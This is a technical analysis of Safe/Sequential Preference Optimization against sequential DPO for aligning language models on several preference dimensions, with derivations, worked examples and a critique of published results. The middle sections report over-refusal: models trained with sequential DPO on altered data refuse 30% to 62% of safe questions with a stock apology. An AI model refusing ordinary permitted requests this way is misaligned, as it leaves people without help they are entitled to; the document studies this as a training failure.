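Training moves θ against this gradient, so the difference in brackets raises the probability of y_w, the response annotators preferred on the new dimension, relative to y_l. The weight w, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair contributes to the update, and the β in front scales all pairs equally.

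The first part of w is the usual DPO term, which gives more weight to pairs the model still orders wrongly. It is zero at the start of the round. As φ₂ grows, w falls and the pair gradually stops contributing to the gradient.

SPO adds the second part, αβφ₁, which makes agreeing pairs, where φ₁ is positive, count for more than in DPO, and conflict pairs, where φ₁ is negative, count for less. Lou and colleagues conclude that φ₁ "serves as a regularizer" for the first dimension. (They equate φ₁ with the difference in first-dimension reward, which is strictly βφ₁, but the sign is the same.) They reason that in the second round the model learns mostly from pairs on which it can improve both dimensions, and less from pairs on which it has to give up one for the other.

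The term changes the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. φ₁ is fixed during the round, so it has no gradient of its own, and w is positive however negative φ₁ is. Every conflict pair therefore still pushes the model away from the response it learned to prefer in round one. A penalty based on the current model's first-dimension reward would instead have a gradient that points towards the earlier preference on a conflict pair, and at some point this could balance the gradient from the new label.

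### A conflict pair, step by step

This example uses β = 0.1, α = 0.1 and a conflict pair with φ₁ = −20. Small changes to each token can add up to a gap of 20, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model generates one at a time. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a shift of about 5% in the probability of every token is enough. Multiplying the gap by β gives an implicit reward difference of −2, so round one taught the model to predict that about 88% of people prefer y_l on the first dimension.

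The pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.50 in sequential DPO and σ(−0.2), or 0.45, in SPO. In both methods, the model returns to the SFT model's relative preference between the two responses when φ₂ reaches 20, and beyond that point it favors y_w more than the SFT model did. The table ends when the pair's weight has fallen to 0.05 and it has little influence left.

| Method | Starting weight | Weight when φ₂ = 20 | φ₂ when the weight is 0.05 | φ₁ + φ₂ at that point |
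|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 29.4 | 9.4 |
| SPO, α = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 27.4 | 7.4 |
| SPO, α = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 19.4 | −0.6 |

With α = 0.1, SPO reverses the first preference almost as thoroughly as sequential DPO. With α = 0.5, SPO barely retains the first preference, as the gap falls from 20 to 0.6. For any stopping weight, SPO's φ₂ is lower than DPO's by α times the size of φ₁, a difference of 2 in the second row and 10 in the third.

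The result for α = 0.5 also depends on how the two methods are matched. If each step increases φ₂ in proportion to the pair's weight, and SPO takes as many steps as sequential DPO needs to reach 29.4, SPO reaches 27.7 with α = 0.1 and 20.7 with α = 0.5. Both exceed 20, so the first preference is lost either way.

This calculation treats the pair in isolation, which leaves out the best part of the argument for SPO. All pairs update the same parameters, so weighting some pairs more heavily can change the direction of the combined step even though no single pair changes direction. Suppose that φ₁ is either 20 or −20 on every pair, and that each pair moves the model's general tendency on the first dimension by an amount proportional to the pair's weight. In sequential DPO, the first step starts to erode that tendency once more than 50% of the pairs conflict. In SPO, the threshold is 55% with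 α = 0.1 and 73% with α = 0.5. These thresholds rise somewhat as training continues, because the relative difference between the weights of agreeing and conflicting pairs grows as φ₂ increases.

With more than two rounds, the terms for different dimensions can cancel. The weight in round three is

w = σ(−βφ₃ + αβφ₂ + α(1 − α)βφ₁)

where all three gaps compare the response preferred on the third dimension with the rejected one. Suppose the second round reversed the conflict pair as in the table's middle row, so φ₁ = −20 and φ₂ = 27.4, and the third label agrees with the second. The added terms then come to 0.09, and the pair starts round three with a weight of 0.52, slightly more than in DPO. The first dimension gets no protection on this pair because the second outweighs it.

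### One fixed label has no finite optimum

In the example, the model would have gone further if training had continued past a weight of 0.05. Whether it would ever have stopped depends on how many people labelled the pair.

Suppose that many people compare the two responses on the new dimension and a share p of them prefer y_w. Some labels then favor one order and some the other. With u = βφ₂ − αβφ₁, the average loss on the pair is

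−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − p. The minority's labels push back, and the two forces balance when σ(u) equals p, which gives

φ₂ = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)] + αφ₁

If p is 80%, sequential DPO settles at φ₂ = 13.9 and SPO with α = 0.1 at 11.9. Added to φ₁ = −20, these give totals of −6.1 and −8.1. The first preference survives even without SPO's added term because it was stronger than the second, at 88% against 80%. Here the added term permanently shifts the result by αφ₁ towards the earlier preference, as the closed-form solution predicts.

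If the dataset contains only one label for the pair, p is 1 in the data, whatever people in general think. The derivative σ(u) − 1 is then negative at every finite u, so the loss keeps falling as u increases. The target is therefore infinite, and subtracting 2 leaves it infinite. In this case SPO delays the reversal of the first preference, and whether the reversal happens depends on when training stops.

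Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this weakness in DPO itself. When every label favors one response, the Bradley–Terry formula can match the data only with an infinite reward gap. The best model then gives the losing response zero probability, however large β is, so β no longer limits divergence from the reference model. They point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous in a small sample. This would happen about half the time with three independent annotators, and always with one.

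They demonstrated the effect in a toy setting with three possible responses and no prompt. They compared each pair once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving the top response at every regularization strength they tried. They found that DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, and they expect this to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once. On a conflict pair, the response preferred in round one is usually in this position in round two, because it appears in a single comparison and loses.

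Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less exposed to the problem because developers regularize the separate reward model. This keeps the reward model from reaching the infinite rewards that fitting unanimous labels would require, so the language model trained on it stays closer to its reference. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Early stopping can replace some of it, so in SPO the number of passes through the data may matter as much as α for preserving an earlier preference.

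Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, Identity-PO (IPO). For each pair, it sets a finite target of 1/(2β) for the gap that DPO keeps widening and penalizes the squared distance from that target. With β = 0.1, the target is 5. Once the gap exceeds 5, IPO pushes it back down, which DPO and SPO never do when a pair has a single fixed label. If IPO replaced DPO in the second round of the example, φ₂ would stop at 5 and the total would be −15. But a bounded loss doesn't protect earlier preferences in general. If both rounds used IPO with the same β and fitted the pair exactly, the first would move the gap by −5 and the second by +5, erasing the first round's gain. They tested IPO only on small artificial problems and left language models to later work.

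### Prompts outside the new data

The second-round loss does not check the model's responses to round one's prompts, but the gradient shows how a training step affects them. Let g be the bracketed gradient difference for a pair in the new data, and let g′ be the same difference for a pair from round one, with the response preferred in that round first. A training step of size η on the new pair changes the old pair's log-probability gap by approximately

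ηβw⟨g′, g⟩

The inner product ⟨g′, g⟩ is positive when both pairs push the weights in similar directions. It is negative when they push in opposite directions, in which case the step erodes the old preference.

SPO affects this change only through w, which doesn't measure the inner product. If the two dimensions agree on a new pair whose gradient opposes g′, SPO raises the pair's weight and increases the damage to the old preference. The method helps on old prompts only to the extent that label agreement on new pairs correlates with gradient agreement. Such a correlation is plausible, but the derivation doesn't establish it, so the angles between gradients have to be measured.

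Responses missing from the data cause a similar problem in theoretical work on DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes how DPO's training loss can keep improving while the quality of the generated text stagnates or even falls below that of the initial model. Guarantees for standard DPO depend on how well the data cover the responses of every model that training might produce. Some modified versions, including one that adds supervised fine-tuning to the loss, need data that cover only the responses of a single good model. Coverage is poorest when a second round of training uses none of the first round's prompts.

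### How often φ₁ has the right sign

The added term helps on a conflict pair only if φ₁ is negative there. Suppose annotators would prefer y_l on the first dimension, but the first round moved the model towards y_w, so that φ₁ is 20 instead of −20. The pair then starts with a weight of 0.55, and φ₂ reaches 31.4 when the weight has fallen to 0.05. Sequential DPO reaches 29.4, so SPO pushes the model further against the annotators' first preference here.

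The error would come from the implicit reward. The term φ₁ always measures exactly how the first round changed the model's preference between the two responses. But the floor in SPO's original optimization problem is on the reward R₁, which represents what people prefer, and φ₁ and R₁ can differ on responses outside the first round's data.

Rafailov and colleagues found early signs that DPO models generalize about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, but they called for more comprehensive study. Later results for DPO's implicit reward have mostly been unfavorable. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compared three kinds of reward model built from the same language model: one that scores a response as a whole, one that builds its score from token probabilities without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out comparisons from the same distribution, the first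 was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the cause of the gap in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model adds a small layer that turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so two responses with the same meaning usually get similar scores. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to favor one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they proved that the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on unseen responses.

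They illustrated this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Four responses expressing agreement were always preferred, and four expressing disagreement were always rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%, but the implicit models ranked almost every paraphrased pair in the wrong order.

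This was an artificial test with only eight training responses. Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated UltraFeedback responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
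| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward is clearly worse when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. It does about as well or better when the subject changes, and Razin and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

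*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes one implicit reward, taken from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO. The implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size. The models differ in more than reward type, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the gap than the controlled experiments of Razin and colleagues.

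How much these errors matter for SPO depends on the data. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the second round can reuse the pairs from the first, so φ₁ mostly reflects labels the model has already fitted and depends little on generalization. With HH-RLHF, φ₁ is an extrapolation to new prompts. If its sign were right on 64.6% of pairs, the result for held-out UltraFeedback, and wrong values were as large as correct ones, the average push in the right direction would be about 29% of what a perfect φ₁ would give. At 72.0% accuracy, it would be 44%. However, accuracy ignores the size of errors, so the loss would be smaller if the wrong signs mostly occurred where φ₁ is close to zero.

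A developer could replace βφ₁ with the difference between two scores from an explicit reward model. This would probably help where the second round's responses differ from the first round's mainly in wording. But it would require the separate reward model that SPO was designed to avoid.

A model with an accurate φ₁ may still not write the better response. Razin and colleagues trained a language model's implicit reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified correct cycles in the test set with 99.3% accuracy, but the model could not generate a single correct one.

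### How much protection the argument supports

For a conflict pair with one fixed label, a simple condition shows when the first preference survives. If φ₁ has the right sign and training stops when the pair's weight has fallen to w, then φ₁ + φ₂ is still negative only if

(1 + α) · β · |φ₁| > log[(1 − w)/w]

With β = 0.1 and a stopping weight of 0.05, sequential DPO keeps the first preference on a conflict pair when φ₁ is below −29.4, and SPO with α = 0.1 keeps it when φ₁ is below −26.8. SPO's added term therefore changes the outcome only for pairs with φ₁ between these two values. Both methods reverse the preference on pairs where the first round had a weaker effect, with φ₁ above −26.8. Keeping the first preference on the pair with φ₁ = −20 requires an α of at least 0.47, or at least 1.30 if training continues until the weight is 0.01.

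The gradient argument supports the claim that, on conflict pairs in the new data, SPO reverses less of an earlier preference than sequential DPO with the same β and stopping point, provided that φ₁ has the right sign, and that the difference grows with α. It does not show that alignment with earlier dimensions is guaranteed, even on the training pairs. At α = 0.1, a large benefit would have to come mainly through the weights that all pairs share, with the emphasis on agreeing pairs leading the model to learn different general patterns. The gradient of a single pair cannot show whether this happens, so the size of the benefit has to be measured experimentally.

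## The SPO experiments at 7 and 13 billion parameters

In Lou and colleagues' experiments, SPO kept much more of the earlier preference than sequential DPO. At α = 0.1, the difference was far larger than one would expect from the gradient of a single conflict pair. The difference was largest on data they had altered to make helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, where much of it seems to come from refusals to answer. In a later trial, other researchers found a large benefit with one model and a much smaller, less consistent benefit with another.

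### Models, data and order of training

Lou and colleagues used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Llama 2, a model family Meta released in 2023. They made the SFT models by training for two epochs, or complete passes, on Alpaca, a dataset of example answers. For each preference dimension, they then trained LoRA adapters for two epochs, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Sequential DPO used the same settings as SPO except for α, which was 0 instead of 0.1.

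The main training set was PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, in its original form and in an altered one. According to the appendix to the first version of *SPO*, Lou and colleagues took every pair with one harmless and one harmful response and replaced the harmless one with the same sentence: "Sorry, but as an AI assistant, I cannot provide any information on this." They labelled the harmful response as more helpful and left the harmlessness label unchanged, so every altered pair is a conflict pair.

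On the original data, the models learned harmlessness first and helpfulness second. Lou and colleagues reversed the order for the altered data because the repeated refusal could make a model overfit to harmlessness and lose variety in its language. SPO is supposed to protect the earlier preference, which is harmlessness on the original data and helpfulness on the altered data. Since the data and the order changed together, a difference between the two sets of results could come from either.

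They compared SPO with six baselines on the altered data:

- Safe RLHF, with its separate reward and cost models.
- RLHF with reward shaping, which combines the two qualities into one reward.
- DPO on merged labels that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.
- Sequential DPO.
- DPO on helpfulness alone.
- DPO on harmlessness alone.

The merged-label baseline is a weak test of merging, because Lou and colleagues chose the preferred response at random when both responses in a pair were harmless. They could have used the helpfulness label to choose instead. They ran the two RLHF methods with default settings, so those results may partly reflect a lack of tuning for this data.

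The experiments also omit a useful baseline, sequential DPO with a lower β in the first round, which in the ideal case matches SPO. They therefore show that SPO does better than sequential DPO at one setting of β, but not that SPO's added term does better than adjusting β.

### How GPT-4 scored the answers

The experiments tested helpfulness on 2,300 questions from HH-RLHF (HH-helpful) and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction-following. They tested harmlessness on 2,300 questions from HH-RLHF (HH-harmless) and 300 from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo rated SPO's answer and a baseline's answer from 1 to 5 on intent understanding, language quality, helpfulness and safety. The final score was the average of the first three ratings on the helpfulness sets, and of intent understanding, language quality and safety on the harmlessness sets.

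Two thirds of the "harmlessness" score therefore comes from intent understanding and language quality rather than safety. If a curt refusal gets 5 for safety but 3 for each of the other two, and a fuller answer gets 4 on all three, the fuller answer has the higher average, 4.00 to 3.67, even though GPT-4 rated it less safe.

*SPO* also compares GPT-4's judgements with those of human annotators on 1,450 pairs of answers. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs for safety, 76.2% for intent understanding, 66.6% for language quality and 63.7% for helpfulness. For comparison, Lou and colleagues cite agreement of about 70% in the original DPO paper. GPT-4 was thus least reliable on helpfulness, where SPO's advantage over sequential DPO was largest. Random errors would pull the win rates towards 50% and understate that advantage, but a bias towards longer or more polished answers could exaggerate it.

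### Results on the altered data

The table gives SPO's win rate against each baseline, so a figure above 50% favors SPO.

| Size | Test set | Safe RLHF | RLHF with reward shaping | DPO, merged labels | Sequential DPO | DPO, helpfulness only | DPO, harmlessness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HH-helpful | 77.7% | 80.8% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| 7B | AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 67.6% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 47.7% | 68.6% |
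| 7B | HH-harmless | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.7% | 41.9% | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.8% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 40.5% | 65.8% | 46.3% |
| 13B | HH-helpful | 82.8% | 85.3% | 59.9% | 81.5% | 47.2% | 64.0% |
| 13B | AlpacaEval | 74.4% | 73.4% | 59.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| 13B | HH-harmless | 53.1% | 75.0% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 76.1% | 51.8% |
| 13B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.3% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 77.6% | 51.0% |

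At 7B, SPO gave a better answer than sequential DPO on about four in five helpfulness questions but did worse on harmlessness, the dimension trained last, which is the expected trade-off. At 13B, SPO did better than sequential DPO on both dimensions.

Lou and colleagues attribute the 13B result to the larger model's greater capacity. They say that under sequential DPO the model overfitted to harmlessness and always gave extremely simple but harmless answers. Such answers would lose points for intent understanding and language quality, so SPO could win on the harmlessness sets without being any safer. Separate safety ratings would show whether it was safer, but the reported win rates combine all three ratings.

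The standard error from the choice of prompts is about 2.9 percentage points on the PKU-SafeRLHF set, 1.8 on AlpacaEval and 1.0 on the two HH-RLHF sets. SPO's 54.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF at 13B is therefore compatible with no difference. Its 57.5% on HH-harmless is too high to be explained by sampling error, and the helpfulness results are far outside it. But these standard errors do not include variation between training runs, and Lou and colleagues report a single result for each setting.

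Two model sizes are also too few to show a trend. SPO's win rate over sequential DPO on HH-helpful was 81.5% at both sizes, and on AlpacaEval it rose only from 78.0% to 81.5%. These figures are at most weak evidence that greater capacity makes forgetting worse.

### How much SPO itself forgot

Win rates over sequential DPO compare final models, so they don't measure forgetting. The table's column for the helpfulness-only baseline comes close to measuring it. On the altered data, SPO's first round was DPO on helpfulness, and this baseline appears to use the same starting model, data and settings, so it should be nearly equivalent to π1, the model before SPO's second round.

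Against this baseline, SPO won 47.9% and 47.7% of helpfulness comparisons at 7B, and 47.2% and 44.1% at 13B. These figures would be about 50% if the second round had not reduced helpfulness. It therefore seems to have made the model slightly less helpful, most clearly on AlpacaEval at 13B, where the shortfall is more than three standard errors. In return, SPO's answers beat the baseline's on 63% to 78% of harmlessness questions.

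Lou and colleagues do not report the same comparison for sequential DPO, but they plot rewards during the second round. They scored the models' answers with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and found that helpfulness fell significantly under sequential DPO, especially at 13B, while SPO largely preserved it.

Sequential DPO, which trained the model on helpfulness and then harmlessness, may have done more than erase the gains from the first round. Judged by results against SPO, the model ended up less helpful than one trained only on harmlessness. SPO beat the sequential DPO model on 78.0% to 81.5% of helpfulness questions, but beat the harmlessness-only model on 64.0% to 68.6%. Win rates against a shared opponent don't always predict how two models would compare directly, but the pattern holds on both helpfulness sets and at both sizes.

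If sequential DPO had lost everything it learned in the first round, it would only have fallen to the level of the harmlessness-only model. It fell further, which suggests that the second round damaged the model in some other way, for example by making it repeat the refusal on questions that did not call for one. Part of SPO's advantage would then come from avoiding this damage, which matters in practice but is different from preserving a learned preference.

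### The effect of α

Lou and colleagues repeated the second round at 7B with six values of α and scored the results with the same reward and cost models. The AAAI version of the paper gives these averages:

| α | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 7.05 | −0.74 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

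Helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls with every increase in α, as the theory predicts. Raising α from 0 to 0.05 adds 5.11 points of helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by 0.99 points, so even weak protection restores most of the helpfulness in these models. Strengthening the protection from 0.1 to 0.7 adds only 0.31 points of helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by 2.60.

The negative harmlessness rewards at α = 0.5 and 0.7 could be a serious problem. If the reward is Safe RLHF's cost with its sign reversed, a negative average means that the average response scored as harmful. The helpfulness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF disregard harm, so a model that retains the helpfulness preference too strongly will also keep carrying out dangerous requests.

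The table leaves out the scores of π1, the model the second round started from. Helpfulness ends far higher with α = 0.05 than with α = 0, but without π1's score we can't tell whether 6.53 is slightly or substantially below the starting level.

### Refusals of safe questions

Lou and colleagues also counted refusals on 200 harmless questions from AlpacaEval. They trained the 7B models for two epochs on helpfulness and then five on harmlessness, again with the altered data. To find refusals, they searched the answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "as an AI assistant" and checked by hand.

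| Epoch of harmlessness training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 62.5% | 30.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| SPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SPO clearly does better here. The SPO model refused none of the 200 questions, which, even allowing for sampling error, rules out a true refusal rate much above 1.5%. Lou and colleagues describe the refusals under sequential DPO as overfitting to harmlessness. However, overfitting usually grows with training, and the DPO model refused most often after just one epoch. The refusal sentence appears in every altered pair, so the model may have learned it quickly and then used it too widely.

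The test shows that SPO prevents the kind of damage the altered data were designed to cause. It covers only safe questions, so it doesn't show whether a model trained with SPO still refuses when it should.

### Why α = 0.05 changes so much

In the ideal case, raising α from 0 to 0.05 raises the weight on helpfulness only from 1 to 1.05. In the experiment, it produced 89% of the gain in helpfulness reward that came from raising α to 0.7. Such a large effect from such a small change is easier to explain if α mainly stopped the model from refusing.

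A small weight can determine which response is more likely when two rewards nearly cancel, as they do when one response in a pair is the refusal. In the ideal solution, SPO multiplies sequential DPO's odds of giving one response rather than another by exp(αφ₁), where φ₁ is the first round's gap between those two responses. Helpfulness training makes φ₁ negative for the refusal compared with an ordinary answer.

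Suppose that φ₁ is −40, which corresponds to an implicit reward difference of −4, and that sequential DPO refuses 46% of the time, its rate on safe questions after five epochs. With α = 0.05, the odds of refusing fall by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the refusal rate drops to about 10%. With α = 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of e⁴, or 55, and the rate drops to about 1.5%. Few refusals then remain, which would explain why helpfulness rises so slowly at higher α.

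Lou and colleagues do not report φ₁, so −40 is an assumption, but the altered data make a large gap plausible. During helpfulness training, every altered pair has the same refusal as its rejected response. The updates from these pairs should reinforce each other, and because the refusal is never the preferred response in them, the DPO loss keeps pushing its probability down.

The α = 0 run may also have gone badly by chance. The comparison with the harmlessness-only model suggests a breakdown, but a single run can't show how often that happens. Repeated runs with α at 0.01 or 0.02 would help separate the two explanations, because the refusal calculation predicts a gradual change over that range. Repeating the α test on the original data would show how much the effect depends on the fixed refusal. Without such tests, α = 0.05 is not a safe general recommendation.

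### Merging two separately trained models

Lou and colleagues also tested weight averaging as an alternative. They took two reward models, one for each dimension, and averaged their weights equally. The table shows how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 67.1% | 37.1% |
| Harmlessness | 35.4% | 71.0% |
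| Average of the two | 51.2% | 48.2% |

Each original model did much worse than chance on the other dimension, as Bai and colleagues had found on their own data. The averaged model was close to chance on both.

Lou and colleagues then merged two language models trained separately with DPO, one on each dimension. SPO beat the merged model on 79.0% of AlpacaEval questions but on only 41.2% of PKU-SafeRLHF questions. They conclude that the harmless model dominated the merger. The figures are almost the same as SPO's 78.0% and 40.5% against sequential DPO at 7B, so merging and sequential DPO seem to have produced a similar imbalance.

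If the harmless model dominates, the obvious response is to give it a smaller share. Lou and colleagues report only one merged language model, so their result doesn't show whether another mixture would have matched SPO.

### Results on the original data

The original data are a more realistic test because they don't contain the artificial refusals. Lou and colleagues trained the 7B model on harmlessness first and helpfulness second, and also compared SPO with three open models. The table again shows SPO's win rate.

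| Opponent | HH-helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 53.1% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Alpaca | 54.6% | 56.3% | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 55.7% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 49.8% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 48.8% |

SPO's largest advantage over sequential DPO was again on the dimension trained first, now harmlessness. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that SPO protects earlier preferences, because the labels were unaltered and the protected dimension changed with the order of training. Terse refusals are also unlikely to explain the result, since sequential DPO trained on helpfulness last.

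SPO also beat sequential DPO by a small margin on helpfulness, even though nothing in the second round constrained sequential DPO's helpfulness. Better understanding of intent and better language may therefore explain some of SPO's 76% win rates on harmlessness, but the much smaller margins on the helpfulness sets suggest that safety explains most of them.

The Alpaca model was trained on example answers but had no preference training. On both harmlessness sets, SPO did better against sequential DPO than against Alpaca, so sequential DPO may have ended up less harmless than a model with no harmlessness training. The helpfulness labels could cause this directly, because they reward full answers to dangerous requests.

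Against the open models, SPO's advantage on helpfulness was small. It won 54.6% and 56.3% of comparisons with Alpaca and roughly tied with Mistral, which has a stronger base model. Lou and colleagues present this as evidence of strong performance, but all three open models date from 2023. Newer models may also respond differently to a second round of preference training, because they have usually had much more of it beforehand.

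### Four special tokens

To test more than two dimensions, Lou and colleagues built an artificial task from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF-30k examples and four special tokens. They assigned each token its own position: the start of the response, somewhere in the first half, somewhere in the second half, or the end. In each round, the preferred response always contained that round's token, while the other three appeared in either response with 10% probability. A model that learned all four preferences would include every token in every response.

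After one epoch on each dimension, the tokens appeared in the following shares of the 7B models' responses:

| Method | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

Sequential DPO learned the last token almost perfectly and lost the others. The four preferences are compatible, since one response can contain every token, and the later labels neither reward nor penalize the earlier tokens on average. In the ideal case, sequential DPO would have kept them all, so the forgetting was caused by something that the ideal solution leaves out.

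SPO retained far more, but unevenly. It kept the first token in nearly every response and the third in fewer than two thirds. In the ideal case, SPO gives older dimensions more weight, which fits the decline from the first token to the third. But the fourth token, which has the least weight in theory, appeared more often than the second or third. Position could also explain the pattern, because a model can learn to put a token at the start or end of a response more easily than in the middle. Testing the same tokens in a different training order would separate the effects of weight and position. SPO's better retention of earlier tokens came with weaker learning of the last one, at 83.3% compared with 99.7% for sequential DPO.

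The added term can help here even though the two responses in most pairs don't differ on a given earlier token. If the 10% chance applies to each response separately, they differ in 18% of pairs, and the preferred response has the token in half of those. Sequential DPO initially gives both halves the same weight, so they cancel. Suppose the first round created an implicit reward difference of 5 in favor of its token. With α = 0.1, SPO then starts with a weight of 0.62 on pairs where the preferred response has the token and 0.38 on pairs where the other response has it, which gives the model a small but steady push to keep the token.

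The AAAI version of the paper adds a result for MODPO, which trains on all the dimensions in one round. None of MODPO's responses contained all four tokens. Lou and colleagues say that MODPO had very little data aligned across all four dimensions. Under the same 10% assumption, only about one preferred response in a thousand would contain all four tokens.

However, MODPO doesn't need such data. It needs only reward models for the other dimensions, and according to *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, a developer can train these once or get them from public sources. Because MODPO's loss is also so close to SPO's, its score of zero is more likely due to how Lou and colleagues set it up, or to the difference between one round and four, than to a weakness in the loss. They give too little detail about the MODPO run to tell which.

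### Four dimensions of HelpSteer2

On HelpSteer2, Lou and colleagues trained the models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. They compared SPO with sequential DPO and with a merger of four DPO models, one for each dimension.

| SPO's win rate against | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 57.3% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 49.4% |
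| Merged DPO models | 66.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 53.3% |

SPO did modestly better than sequential DPO on the three earlier dimensions and matched it on the last. This is what should happen if SPO protects earlier preferences, and the loss on the newest dimension seen in the token test did not appear here. The coherence result is the most informative because only the verbosity round came after coherence training, whereas the helpfulness round was followed by training on the nearly identical preference for correctness.

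These win rates have a standard error of roughly two percentage points if Lou and colleagues used the whole validation set, which has about 500 prompts. The advantages of 5 to 8 points are probably real, but they are much smaller than those on the altered safety data. SPO also beat the four DPO models before they were merged, winning 56.2%, 56.0%, 70.1% and 61.0% of comparisons. SPO had four rounds of training and each DPO model had only one, so these results don't show that SPO retained everything a model could learn in a single round.

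### SPO in later experiments

Later researchers have used SPO as a baseline for their own methods, with other models and settings, rather than repeating the original training with the same models and data. *STAGE* (2026) adapts SPO to 15 stages, ordering the objectives from easy to hard in one version and from hard to easy in another. The stages divide the training data by source, as a substitute for separate preference labels. Each stage also limits the KL divergence from the previous model, which ordinary sequential DPO already does implicitly, so the adaptation is a poor test of SPO's added term.

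Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *OrthAlign*, which proposes a competing way to protect earlier preferences. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B first on harmlessness, then on helpfulness and, in some runs, on truthfulness as well. The harmlessness data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the rest came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

Lin and colleagues measure harmlessness by giving each model the harmful requests in AdvBench and reporting the share of responses that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B labels harmless. This measures harm alone, unlike the combined score that Lou and colleagues used. For the dimension trained last, the table gives a win rate for helpfulness or a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The DPO baseline appears to be sequential, since they describe the whole comparison as sequential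 preference optimization.

| Model and later data | Last dimension | Harmlessness: DPO | Harmlessness: SPO | Last dimension: DPO | Last dimension: SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 66.53 | 62.69 | 72.29 | 66.08 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | 71.24 | 71.15 | 59.24 | 61.24 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | Helpfulness | 50.96 | 69.80 | 74.16 | 73.41 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | 45.07 | 84.72 | 69.05 | 63.21 |
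| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 52.69 | 58.42 | 67.03 | 64.22 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | Truthfulness | 51.92 | 66.15 | 66.50 | 62.01 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 27.11 | 68.07 | 66.55 | 61.57 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Truthfulness | 39.23 | 84.03 | 66.01 | 56.25 |

With Mistral, SPO kept 19 to 45 points more harmlessness than DPO. With Llama 3, it was 6 and 14 points ahead after three rounds but had no advantage after two. SPO's truthfulness scores were lower than DPO's in all four three-round runs, which again shows that protecting earlier dimensions can lower scores on later ones.

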